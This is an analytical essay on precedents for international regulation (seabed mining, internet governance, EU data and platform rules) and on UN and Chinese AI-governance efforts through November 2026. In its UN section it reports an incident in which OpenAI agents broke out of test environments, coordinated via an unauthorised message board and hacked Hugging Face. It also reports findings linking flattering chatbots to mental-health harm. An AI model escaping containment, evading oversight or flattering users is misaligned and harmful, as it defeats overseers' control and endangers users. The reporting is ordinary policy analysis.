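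Defenders of the Authority can answer that it existed before the mining did and has kept order so far. It deserves little credit for the first decade or so, since low metal prices would have kept companies from mining anyway. The best evidence of its influence is that Lockheed Martin, which did not need its permission and still holds two of the American licences from 1984, put off exploring at sea. The company wanted the Authority to recognise its rights first, which required the United States to join. This isn't proof, since a company has an interest in blaming the law instead of poor prospects. But The Metals Company also spent years working within the Authority's system before it turned to the US government, and no other country is known to accept applications to mine the international seabed outside that system.

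Another advantage of the early start is that governments can more easily support a pause. Forty-six can call for one partly because none of them has miners who would lose their jobs or factories that depend on nodules. If companies had been mining since 1985, as the negotiators expected, many of these governments would find a pause much harder to support.

So the defenders have the better case up to now, but that may change. Researchers at the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore point out that the missing rules and faster American licensing give companies an opening to mine without the Authority. If The Metals Company gets its permit, mines and finds buyers, others will follow. The Authority's members do have some influence over this. The Authority says they have a duty not to recognise mining outside its rules, and The Metals Company is based in Canada, which is a member.

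Maas lists the seabed rules as an example of lawyers acting too early, alongside the debates of the 1960s and 1970s about a worldwide regime for controlling the weather and a 1950s discussion of a treaty for the centre of the Earth. Maas also gives an example of the opposite mistake. In 1970 the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an International Environmental Agency, but governments did not create it, and environmental law has been fragmented ever since.

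### What carries over to AI

The parts of the seabed regime that lasted were general: a principle, a membership open to all and a place to negotiate. The detailed economic terms did not survive. An AI treaty written now would run the same risk if it relied on a forecast for 2040 to fix how countries must share the profits of AI, or to limit AI output to protect existing jobs. Leaving the details for later is safer, but the mining code shows that they can be delayed for decades when many members prefer no rules.

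AI is also further along than seabed mining was in 1967 or is today, because about a billion people already use it. The comparison fits only AI systems that nobody has built yet, such as ones that are better than people at nearly everything.

Delay is also much less harmful in seabed mining than in AI. Nodules grow a few millimetres in a million years and will still be there when the mining code is ready. AI developers will not wait, and an office that took as long to found as the Authority did would open in 2053.

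The biggest difference between the Authority and an AI office is what the Authority can offer companies. A mining company has to spend heavily for years before it sells any metal, so it wants a right to its site that other countries will respect. For most of the world, only the Authority can grant that right, which gives even a weak institution some leverage over companies. AI developers don't need such a right to train a model, so an early AI office would need to control something else they can't do without. At the moment, the most plausible candidate is advanced chips.

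## The internet, which spread without a central regulator

The internet is the closest precedent for what many people expect of AI. In 1995 less than 1% of the world's population used it, and twenty years later 40% did. No organisation ever regulated it as a whole. The strictest rules on personal data and social media came only when about half the world was online, so they are a good test of whether a technology can become too embedded to regulate. So far, these late rules have changed what companies do, at considerable cost, but have done much less to weaken the companies that came to dominate.

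### How fast people went online

The figures up to 2023 come from the World Bank's *Internet users for the World*. The 2025 figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN's telecommunications agency.

| Year | Share of world population online | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.7% | The EU passes its first data protection law |
| 1998 | 3.1% | ICANN takes on the management of names and numbers |
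| 2000 | 6.7% | Original deadline for the US government to give up its oversight |
| 2003 | 12.2% | World Summit on the Information Society opens in Geneva |
| 2005 | 15.6% | The summit ends in Tunis |
| 2006 | 17.3% | Internet Governance Forum meets for the first time |
| 2012 | 33.5% | Attempt to widen the ITU's role fails in Dubai |
| 2016 | 42.9% | US oversight of domain names ends |
| 2018 | 48.6% | The EU's stricter data protection law takes effect |
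| 2023 | 67.4% | The EU's Digital Services Act starts to apply to the largest platforms |
| 2025 | 74% | The UN reviews the summit's results; Australia bars under-16s from social media |

These statistics count anyone who has gone online in the past three months, according to Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun*, so they include people who barely depend on the internet. Access also varies widely between countries. By 2000 almost half of Americans were online, but 99% of people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were not. Even in 2026 the share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to the ITU. The internet became ambient in rich countries within about twenty years, but it still isn't in the poorest.

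AI has started faster than the internet did, reaching roughly a billion people within four years of ChatGPT's launch, but it could rely on phones and internet connections that people already had.

### One body for names and numbers

Every computer on the internet needs a numerical address that no other computer is using. People type names like un.org instead, and a directory called the domain name system translates them. A computer that doesn't have the address stored sends a query to a root server, which returns the location of the directory for names ending in .org. That directory points it to the United Nations' servers. All the root servers hold copies of the same short list, the root zone file. Whoever controls this list decides which endings exist. If there were two rival lists, the same name could lead to different places.

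Jon Postel, a computer scientist, began keeping the internet's lists of names and numbers as a graduate student and did so for years under contracts with the US military. By the mid-1990s a private company, Network Solutions, registered all the .com names and charged $50 a year for each. Businesses wanted competition, and trademark owners were fighting people who had registered their brands. In 1996 engineers set up a committee, with the ITU taking part, to design a new system. The effort failed, partly because critics thought engineers dominated it and business had too little say.

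In January 1998 the US Commerce Department proposed handing the management of internet names and addresses to a new private non-profit corporation. The final policy, NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), made the corporation responsible for allocating blocks of addresses, overseeing the root servers, deciding when to add new domain endings, and coordinating the other technical codes that networks must share. In October the department approved the creation of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Formation of ICANN*.

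ICANN's founding time was therefore about nine months. Its empowering time was little more than a year, since by the end of 1999 anyone who registered a .com name had to accept its procedure for settling trademark disputes. No treaty organisation has been nearly as quick. ICANN could move fast because one government already controlled the root zone file, a list that every network already used, so nobody had to ratify a treaty or admit inspectors. AI has no equivalent of that file. Two companies can train models without sharing any list, so a new AI office would first have to create a point of control.

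NTIA, the part of the Commerce Department that wrote the policy, doubted that "one plan or one body" should govern the internet. ICANN got no authority over content, privacy or competition, which remained matters for national law. Congress had already made the most important choice about content in 1996, when 1.3% of the world's population was online, by protecting websites from most liability for what their users post. Social media companies grew under this law. An early decision to regulate lightly can be as hard to undo as a strict one, and Congress has narrowed the law significantly only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking.

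### Why governments never agreed on a UN council

Many governments disliked an arrangement in which only the United States approved changes to the root zone file. They raised this at the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003, but could not agree, and asked the UN secretary-general to appoint a group of experts. The forty members came from governments, companies and civil society. In their report, the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) offered four models:

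| Model | Who would oversee names and numbers | Who would deal with wider issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council under the UN, led by governments | The same council, including spam, privacy and cybercrime |
| 2 | No new overseer; perhaps a stronger advisory role for governments in ICANN | A discussion forum |
| 3 | An International Internet Council, led by governments | The same council, where no other intergovernmental body was responsible |
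| 4 | A reformed ICANN linked to the UN, which a government committee would supervise | A separate policy council, plus a forum for coordination |

The proposed Global Internet Council is the closest parallel in the internet's history to an international office for AI. It would have set policy, helped governments negotiate treaties and arbitrated disputes.

The United States stayed out of the Working Group on Internet Governance so that it would not have to agree to the group's report, according to IP-Watch. Shortly before the report was published, the United States announced that it did not intend to give up control of the root zone file, as Geist (2005) noted in *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*. Ito (2005), in *WGIG Report*, recalled that many people suspected the ITU wanted to take over ICANN's role and was looking for a report to justify it, though Ito found the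 group's views more varied than that.

American officials argued that a private body would be more flexible than governments and could keep up with the technology. Many engineers agreed. They wrote the internet's standards in open meetings where anyone could speak and where working software counted for more than rank. In the ITU, by contrast, each government has one vote, and many of those governments owned telephone monopolies whose business the internet was undercutting. Engineers also feared that governments would use control of the network to restrict what people said on it.

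The American position was inconsistent. In its 1998 policy, the US government said that national governments should not take part in managing internet names and addresses, and it promised to withdraw by September 2000 at the latest, but it did not do so until 2016.

The summit's second meeting, in Tunis in November 2005, ended in a compromise. ICANN stayed in place under American oversight, and the UN created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners talk as equals but make no binding decisions. The forum first met less than a year later.

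Supporters of a larger role for governments tried again in Dubai in December 2012, when ITU members met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give governments authority over internet names and addresses, then withdrew it. The final text was much milder, but it touched on spam and network security, and an attached resolution mentioned the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty, while the United States, Britain and more than fifty others did not.

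In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made US oversight of the root zone harder to defend. The next year the Commerce Department said it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. ICANN became independent on October 1, 2016.

The old argument came up again at the UN's twenty-year review in December 2025. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, written by a supporter of the existing system, says the talks nearly collapsed. Days before the deadline, governments were still contesting 55 of 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Some governments wanted a separate track in the forum where they could negotiate recommendations, but they got a "dialogue among governments" in which everyone else may take part. Companies and campaigners were excluded from the final negotiations, although the text praises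 their participation throughout.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the forum permanent. It also makes general commitments on market power, privacy and the rights of children online, but sets no new rules on any of them. The Global Internet Council still does not exist, twenty-one years after the working group proposed it.

### What late rules on data achieved

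Europe tried regulating early. Its 1995 data protection law already required companies to have a legal reason for using personal data, but each country set its own penalties, and these were small. In 2018 Britain fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed, for letting an app harvest users' data, some of which reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook earned that much in less than ten minutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the old law in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2023 Ireland used it to fine Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

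Though it came late, the GDPR has clearly changed what companies do. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing. The effect was like a 20% rise in the cost of data. Firms that hold less data have less to leak or misuse, though this doesn't prove that people's privacy is better protected.

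Other effects faded or were unwelcome. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share. By the end of the year both changes had mostly disappeared, except in advertising.

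The largest estimate of the harm is for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The urgency argument depends partly on whether these losses came from the rule or from its lateness. Some of the apps that disappeared probably did so because their owners would have had to rebuild them, which an earlier rule would have avoided. But new apps have nothing to rebuild, so the fall in their number came from the rule itself and would probably have been similar if Europe had passed the GDPR in 2005. The numbers therefore overstate how much money governments could have saved by acting sooner.

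### Platforms and children

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. The act can work quickly on something new. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case about a feature that TikTok had just launched in France and Spain, which rewarded people for watching videos. 105 days later, TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the feature. The act has been slower to change established practices. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and took almost two years to impose its first fine under the act, of €120 million.

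There is no good measure yet of whether the act has made platforms safer. Platforms now have to report to a public database when they remove or restrict posts. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million of these reports and found that the platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure.

Australia went further and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media services from December 10, 2025. The country's online safety regulator said the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. That is a lot for a country of 27 million people, and it would be hard to call the law unenforceable. But one child can have several accounts, and the number doesn't measure how many children lied about their age or opened a new account.

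British experience suggests that evasion is common, at least at first. When Britain made pornography sites check ages in July 2025, the number of people using VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose from about 650,000 a day to more than 1.4 million. By November it had fallen to about 900,000, according to Ofcom, the regulator. Many of these users were presumably adults who didn't want to prove their age.

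Delaying regulation also harms people. Chesterman describes the present struggle over social media as the result of "two decades of inaction". A child who joined Instagram at 12 in 2012 was an adult long before Australia acted in 2025, so its rule came too late to help them. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and therefore about how much harm the delay did.

The argument for urgency is strongest on market power. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that government lawyers have been "hopelessly outgunned" when they apply existing law, such as competition law, to technology companies. They sometimes win. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about nine in ten queries. A year later the judge banned its exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some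 data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. By then Google had dominated search for about two decades. Dominance also makes the other rules expensive to enforce, because a large company can pay for years of litigation.

### Would an early regulator have done better?

The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* credits the internet's success to the mix of people who govern it. The society is not neutral, having supported this system from the start, but history offers some evidence for its view. In the 1980s international standards bodies, including a committee of the ITU, developed an official set of networking standards called Open Systems Interconnection. European governments backed it, and in 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that used it. Universities and companies preferred the internet's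 simpler standards, which already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. If a central regulator had chosen between the two in 1985, it would very likely have made the wrong choice and picked Open Systems Interconnection.

Early laws also misjudged what people would do with computers. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer-crime law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021.

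A Global Internet Council would have faced the same problem. The working group's priorities in 2005 included spam, the cost of international connections and the distribution of addresses, but not social networks. Facebook was then a website for American students, and YouTube was a few months old. A council with a general mandate could have turned to social media later, but its members would have had to agree on what to do, and they disagreed about free speech from the beginning.

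That disagreement underlies the most serious objection to a UN regulator, which is that it would have served censorship. The 2005 summit took place in Tunisia, which blocked websites and imprisoned people for what they wrote online. In 2011 China and Russia proposed a code of conduct under which governments would help curb information that undermines other countries' political stability. A council in which such governments had a large share of the votes could have given international approval to national censorship, even if it censored nothing itself.

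Governments that are not authoritarian can also use control of domain names to restrict content. In 2005 the US Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx ending for pornography after thousands of Americans complained, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011. In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off names ending in .ru. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. A council of governments would have found it much harder to stay out of the dispute.

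The objection has limits, because the lack of a central body protected people mainly in countries that were already fairly free. China built the world's most elaborate system of censorship without help from the UN. The lack of a central body also left poorer countries with little influence. The EU can make a global company change its product because the company wants 450 million customers, but a country of five million usually can't. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that developing countries complained during the twenty-year review that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the governance of cyberspace as a cautionary tale in which quarrels between major powers led to extreme fragmentation.

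Governments could have given outsiders access to social media companies' data much earlier, with little risk of censorship. For most of the history of social media, only the companies could see in detail what their products showed to children and how long children stayed. The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to request such data from the largest platforms, but the detailed rules for using that right took effect only in October 2025. An international observatory with the same right in 2010 could not have banned anything, but it would have given governments much better evidence about teenagers and social media, and they might have decided years sooner whether to act.

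## The United Nations and AI, 2023 to 2026

In less than three years, the United Nations has set up something close to the observatory that might have helped with social media, but without any right to companies' data. A scientific panel is to report on AI every year, and all governments can discuss AI at an annual dialogue. Neither can require companies or countries to do anything. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries asked UN members to consider a stronger institution, and in November Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight within a year. The United States has rejected international oversight of AI, and China did not sign the leaders' appeal.

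### Why the UN's advisers decided against an agency

Guterres proposed a group of advisers on AI in 2020 but formed it only in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. The High-level Advisory Body on AI had about forty members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, who served as individuals. They published their conclusions in September 2024.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) points out that most countries had no part in writing the existing international principles on AI. It looks at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, had joined none.

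Under their terms of reference, the advisers had to consider what a new international agency for AI might do, what form it could take and when to create it. They did not recommend one. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

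The advisers also found no existing agency that could simply be copied for AI. Nuclear inspectors look for weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither. The UN's aviation and shipping agencies deal with settled technologies whose civilian uses are easy to tell from military ones. Finance offered a different approach, since bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, get countries to comply without a treaty.

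The advisers would reconsider an agency if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They gave three examples of what might justify one: developers being about to build AI that nobody could control or contain, someone releasing systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or AI showing signs of "superintelligence", which they said it did not show in 2024.

The first of these has arguably happened. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). People regained control, and OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it was clear whose agents they were. But after this it is hard to describe AI that nobody can contain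 as only a distant prospect.

The advisers left it to member states to decide whether to begin a formal process. They did not say who should announce that the risks had become serious enough, though they suggested that a scientific panel could monitor them. The UN has since created the panel, but its leaders have declined to recommend policies. The advisers also admitted that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, any response may come too late. This is a good argument against their own advice to wait, and they answered it only by proposing more assessments and dialogue.

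### What became of the UN's AI office

The advisers proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat rather than an agency. It would report to the Secretary-General and borrow some staff from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. It would support the panel and the dialogue, advise the Secretary-General and help UN bodies take a common position on AI. The advisers called it "glue". It would have had no authority over states or companies, so it would have been weaker than almost all the international offices campaigners have proposed.

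Governments did not create even this. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted a few days after the advisers' report, they asked for an office for digital technology in general that would absorb the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. It opened in January 2025 as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It does much of the coordinating that the advisers had in mind, but AI is only part of its job.

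The advisers' other recommendations have had mixed results:

| Recommendation, September 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Created; first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Created, but meets once a year |
| Exchange for AI standards | The ITU and two other standards bodies run a shared database |
| Network to build skills and capacity | Guterres announced one in July 2026 |
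| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal |
| Global framework for AI data | A UN working group is discussing data governance in general |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A broader digital office instead |

### The scientific panel

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on September 22, 2024, as part of the larger Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the pact at the last minute to stress that the UN should not interfere in countries' internal affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the pact without a vote.

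In the compact, governments promised to set up a panel and a dialogue, but they took another eleven months to agree on the details. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The resolution is not binding, as BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes. It also limits both bodies to civilian AI, which excludes the military uses that governments are least willing to discuss.

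The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. At a summit in New Delhi the same month, Guterres described the panel as the start of a "practical architecture" for cooperation on AI, Common Dreams reported.

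The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented its preliminary report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

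One of the panel's main arguments is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, a version of the Collingridge dilemma. The co-chairs nevertheless chose not to make policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. The climate panel follows a similar rule. The rule is sensible, because an AI panel that recommended limits on training would probably lose whatever cooperation it gets from governments that oppose them. But it leaves the UN with no body whose job is to recommend how to respond to the danger the panel describes.

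### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which is close to the 118 that the advisers had found outside every major initiative two years earlier. Bringing these countries into the discussion is the clearest thing the UN has achieved on AI so far.

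A larger membership also changes what the members want. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. A country with few computers and little money has more reason to worry about missing out on AI than about how American companies train it. These priorities suggest that an office in which every country had one vote might spend most of its effort on spreading AI, which is a concern for supporters who want an office in order to restrain the most powerful systems.

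Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a later meeting of experts saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Like the Internet Governance Forum, the Dialogue made no binding decisions. The forum is now permanent, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

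These efforts have little funding. The panel and the Dialogue still needed money when the General Assembly created them. The largest sum under discussion is for the Global Fund for AI, which would help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, compared with about $3.45 billion for the UN's whole regular budget that year. In November he was still proposing the fund.

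### Who asked for an oversight body in September 2026

Pressure for something stronger grew quickly after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days later, a candidate to succeed Guterres urged governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

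A group of national leaders, headed by those of Norway and Finland, proposed an oversight body. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on September 21, the day before the General Assembly's annual debate. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

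They want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

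The last of these tasks would fill the gap that the UN's advisers left in 2024 by giving somebody the job of announcing that a threshold had been crossed. But the wording is cautious. The leaders did not propose a treaty, a budget or a date, and "explore" does not commit anyone to act. Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026) lists the important countries that had not signed at first: the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

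In the debate that followed, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with only five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. Guterres asked for regulation of AI in his last address to the General Assembly, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026).

On September 23 France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both spoke. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and asked for global standards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes his warning that "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei wanted governments to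 set common standards for testing, work out how to verify what models can do, and agree that AI must not help build biological weapons.

Industries rarely ask the Security Council to restrain them, and a sceptic might suspect that the companies did not expect to get what they asked for. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies had called for governments to work together on safety but had not shown up in any meaningful way when the UN discussed it. But Amodei and Altman were publicly contradicting their own government, days after President Trump had reminded AI companies of his administration's power over them and singled out Amodei by name.

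### Why the United States says no

The United States used to be more willing to work through the UN. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was nonbinding and passed by consensus. China followed in July with another nonbinding resolution, on helping countries build AI capacity.

American policy changed after Trump returned to office. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral attempts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Yet Trump told the General Assembly the same week that the United States would develop an AI system to help verify the international ban on biological weapons. American diplomats later said that they would cooperate with like-minded countries,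 according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

By 2026 the United States had taken a harsher tone. It voted against appointing the panel's members in February and sent only a working-level official to speak at the Dialogue in July. On September 22, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming, and said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

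The administration's alternative is for companies to regulate themselves. In September Trump brought top executives together to sign an agreement mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Trump's term lasts until January 2029. The new Democratic Congress can pass laws on AI, but the president decides how the United States votes at the UN. If limits on AI training have to work by about 2030, a change of American policy in 2029 would leave almost no time to build an institution that could enforce them. An office could open without the United States, as the Seabed Authority did, but it would have no right to enter the American data centres that hold three-quarters of the computing power the panel counted.

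### What China wants from the UN

China is friendlier to the UN but no more willing to let anyone inspect its AI companies. It did not sign the leaders' appeal. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said all countries should be free to choose the AI technology they want. He warned against small technological blocs that force others to take sides, and promoted open-source models, which are China's speciality. Many poorer countries like this position because it promises them access to AI without membership in an American or European group.

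Releasing models openly is less useful to anyone who wants to control dangerous ones, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. China has also put much of its effort into its own organisation in Shanghai, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July.

The United States and China can still agree on small things. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, which they made outside the UN and without having to give it any authority. The deal falls far short of limits on training, but it fits the view that the most urgent restraints could start with an agreement between the two countries.

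### Guterres's one-year call

While the UN debated, France organised a separate statement called the Paris Call. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 9, the signatories accept a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed, according to President Macron. He wants market access to depend on agreement with the Call's principles, which would give the Call some of the force that trade rules gave the ozone treaties.

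On November 23 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic rules on transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that needed help applying it would get support. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to finish the framework within a year and also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

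This is a much larger request than the advisers made in 2024, when they thought the UN could manage a panel, a forum and "glue". But it is not yet a plan for an office. Guterres did not say who would do the oversight, whether companies would have to cooperate or what would happen to a government that refused. A framework could be a treaty with inspectors or a voluntary checklist, and governments would find it far easier to finish a checklist in a year than a treaty.

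Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a small country should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying them. Small countries could get this condition without a world office if enough of them insisted on it together, but one island has little bargaining power with OpenAI. The switch would also become harder to use as the country came to depend on AI.

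An earlier deadline gives some evidence of how governments treat such requests. In 2023 Guterres asked them to conclude, by 2026, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In Barbados he was still calling for a ban. Experts from many countries have discussed these weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes talks that are still moving towards a legal instrument. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the new deadline.

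### How fast the UN has moved, and what it cannot do

Measured from the advisers' report, the UN has been quick:

| Step | Date | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree in principle to a panel and a dialogue | September 2024 | Days |
| General Assembly creates both | August 2025 | 11 months |
| General Assembly appoints the panel | February 2026 | 17 months |
| First report and first Dialogue | July 2026 | 22 months |

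Founding took eleven months, close to ICANN's nine and far less than the 27 years that governments spent on the Seabed Authority. The UN could move quickly because nobody had to ratify a treaty and governments gave the new bodies no power that a member might fear. The speed is therefore a poor guide to how long an agency with inspectors would take. If the leaders' appeal of September 2026 counts as the first formal proposal for such an agency, and governments moved as fast as they did for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency would come into existence in about May 2030 but would not yet control anything.

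The panel cannot make a company hand over its test results, and the Dialogue cannot pass rules. Guterres can ask governments to negotiate but cannot make them. The General Assembly can only recommend action. Nobody at the UN has the power to enter a data centre, delay a model's release or fine its developer.

In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for comparing the performance of large AI models, and it is now turning this into a testing system, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Tech Policy Press). Governments could write such a standard into law, but the ITU cannot require them to. A common test would still help a future agency, since inspectors need to agree on what they are measuring.

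In theory the Security Council could do much more, because it can impose duties on every country without waiting for them to ratify a treaty. In 2004, for example, it required all governments to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on dangerous AI models would be the fastest legal route to worldwide rules. But the United States and China, the two countries where it would matter most, can each veto it.

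Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only some AI companies and their home governments can slow AI down. She thinks the UN can make sure that other countries also have a say. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. That would be a sensible next step, and a world office could later take over the work. It would also be suitable while the United States refuses anything stronger, although the incident reports would be much less complete if American companies did not take part.

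Oweke expects the next chance to strengthen the panel and the Dialogue to come when governments review them in 2027 or 2028. Any country can introduce a General Assembly resolution before then, and a majority could pass it without American consent. But Oweke thinks the UN will do little more than host discussions unless someone persuades the United States and its allies to value it, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

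## The World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 to 2026

While the United Nations was setting up its panel and dialogue, China was setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. WAICO has a general mandate over civilian AI, and any state can apply to join, so its formal design is the closest yet to an international office for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement less than a year after China proposed it. But WAICO will have no power to inspect, license or punish anyone, and neither the United States nor any EU country has signed. As of November 10, 2026, only China had ratified the agreement, which needs three ratifications to take effect.

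### From a speech to a signing in 355 days

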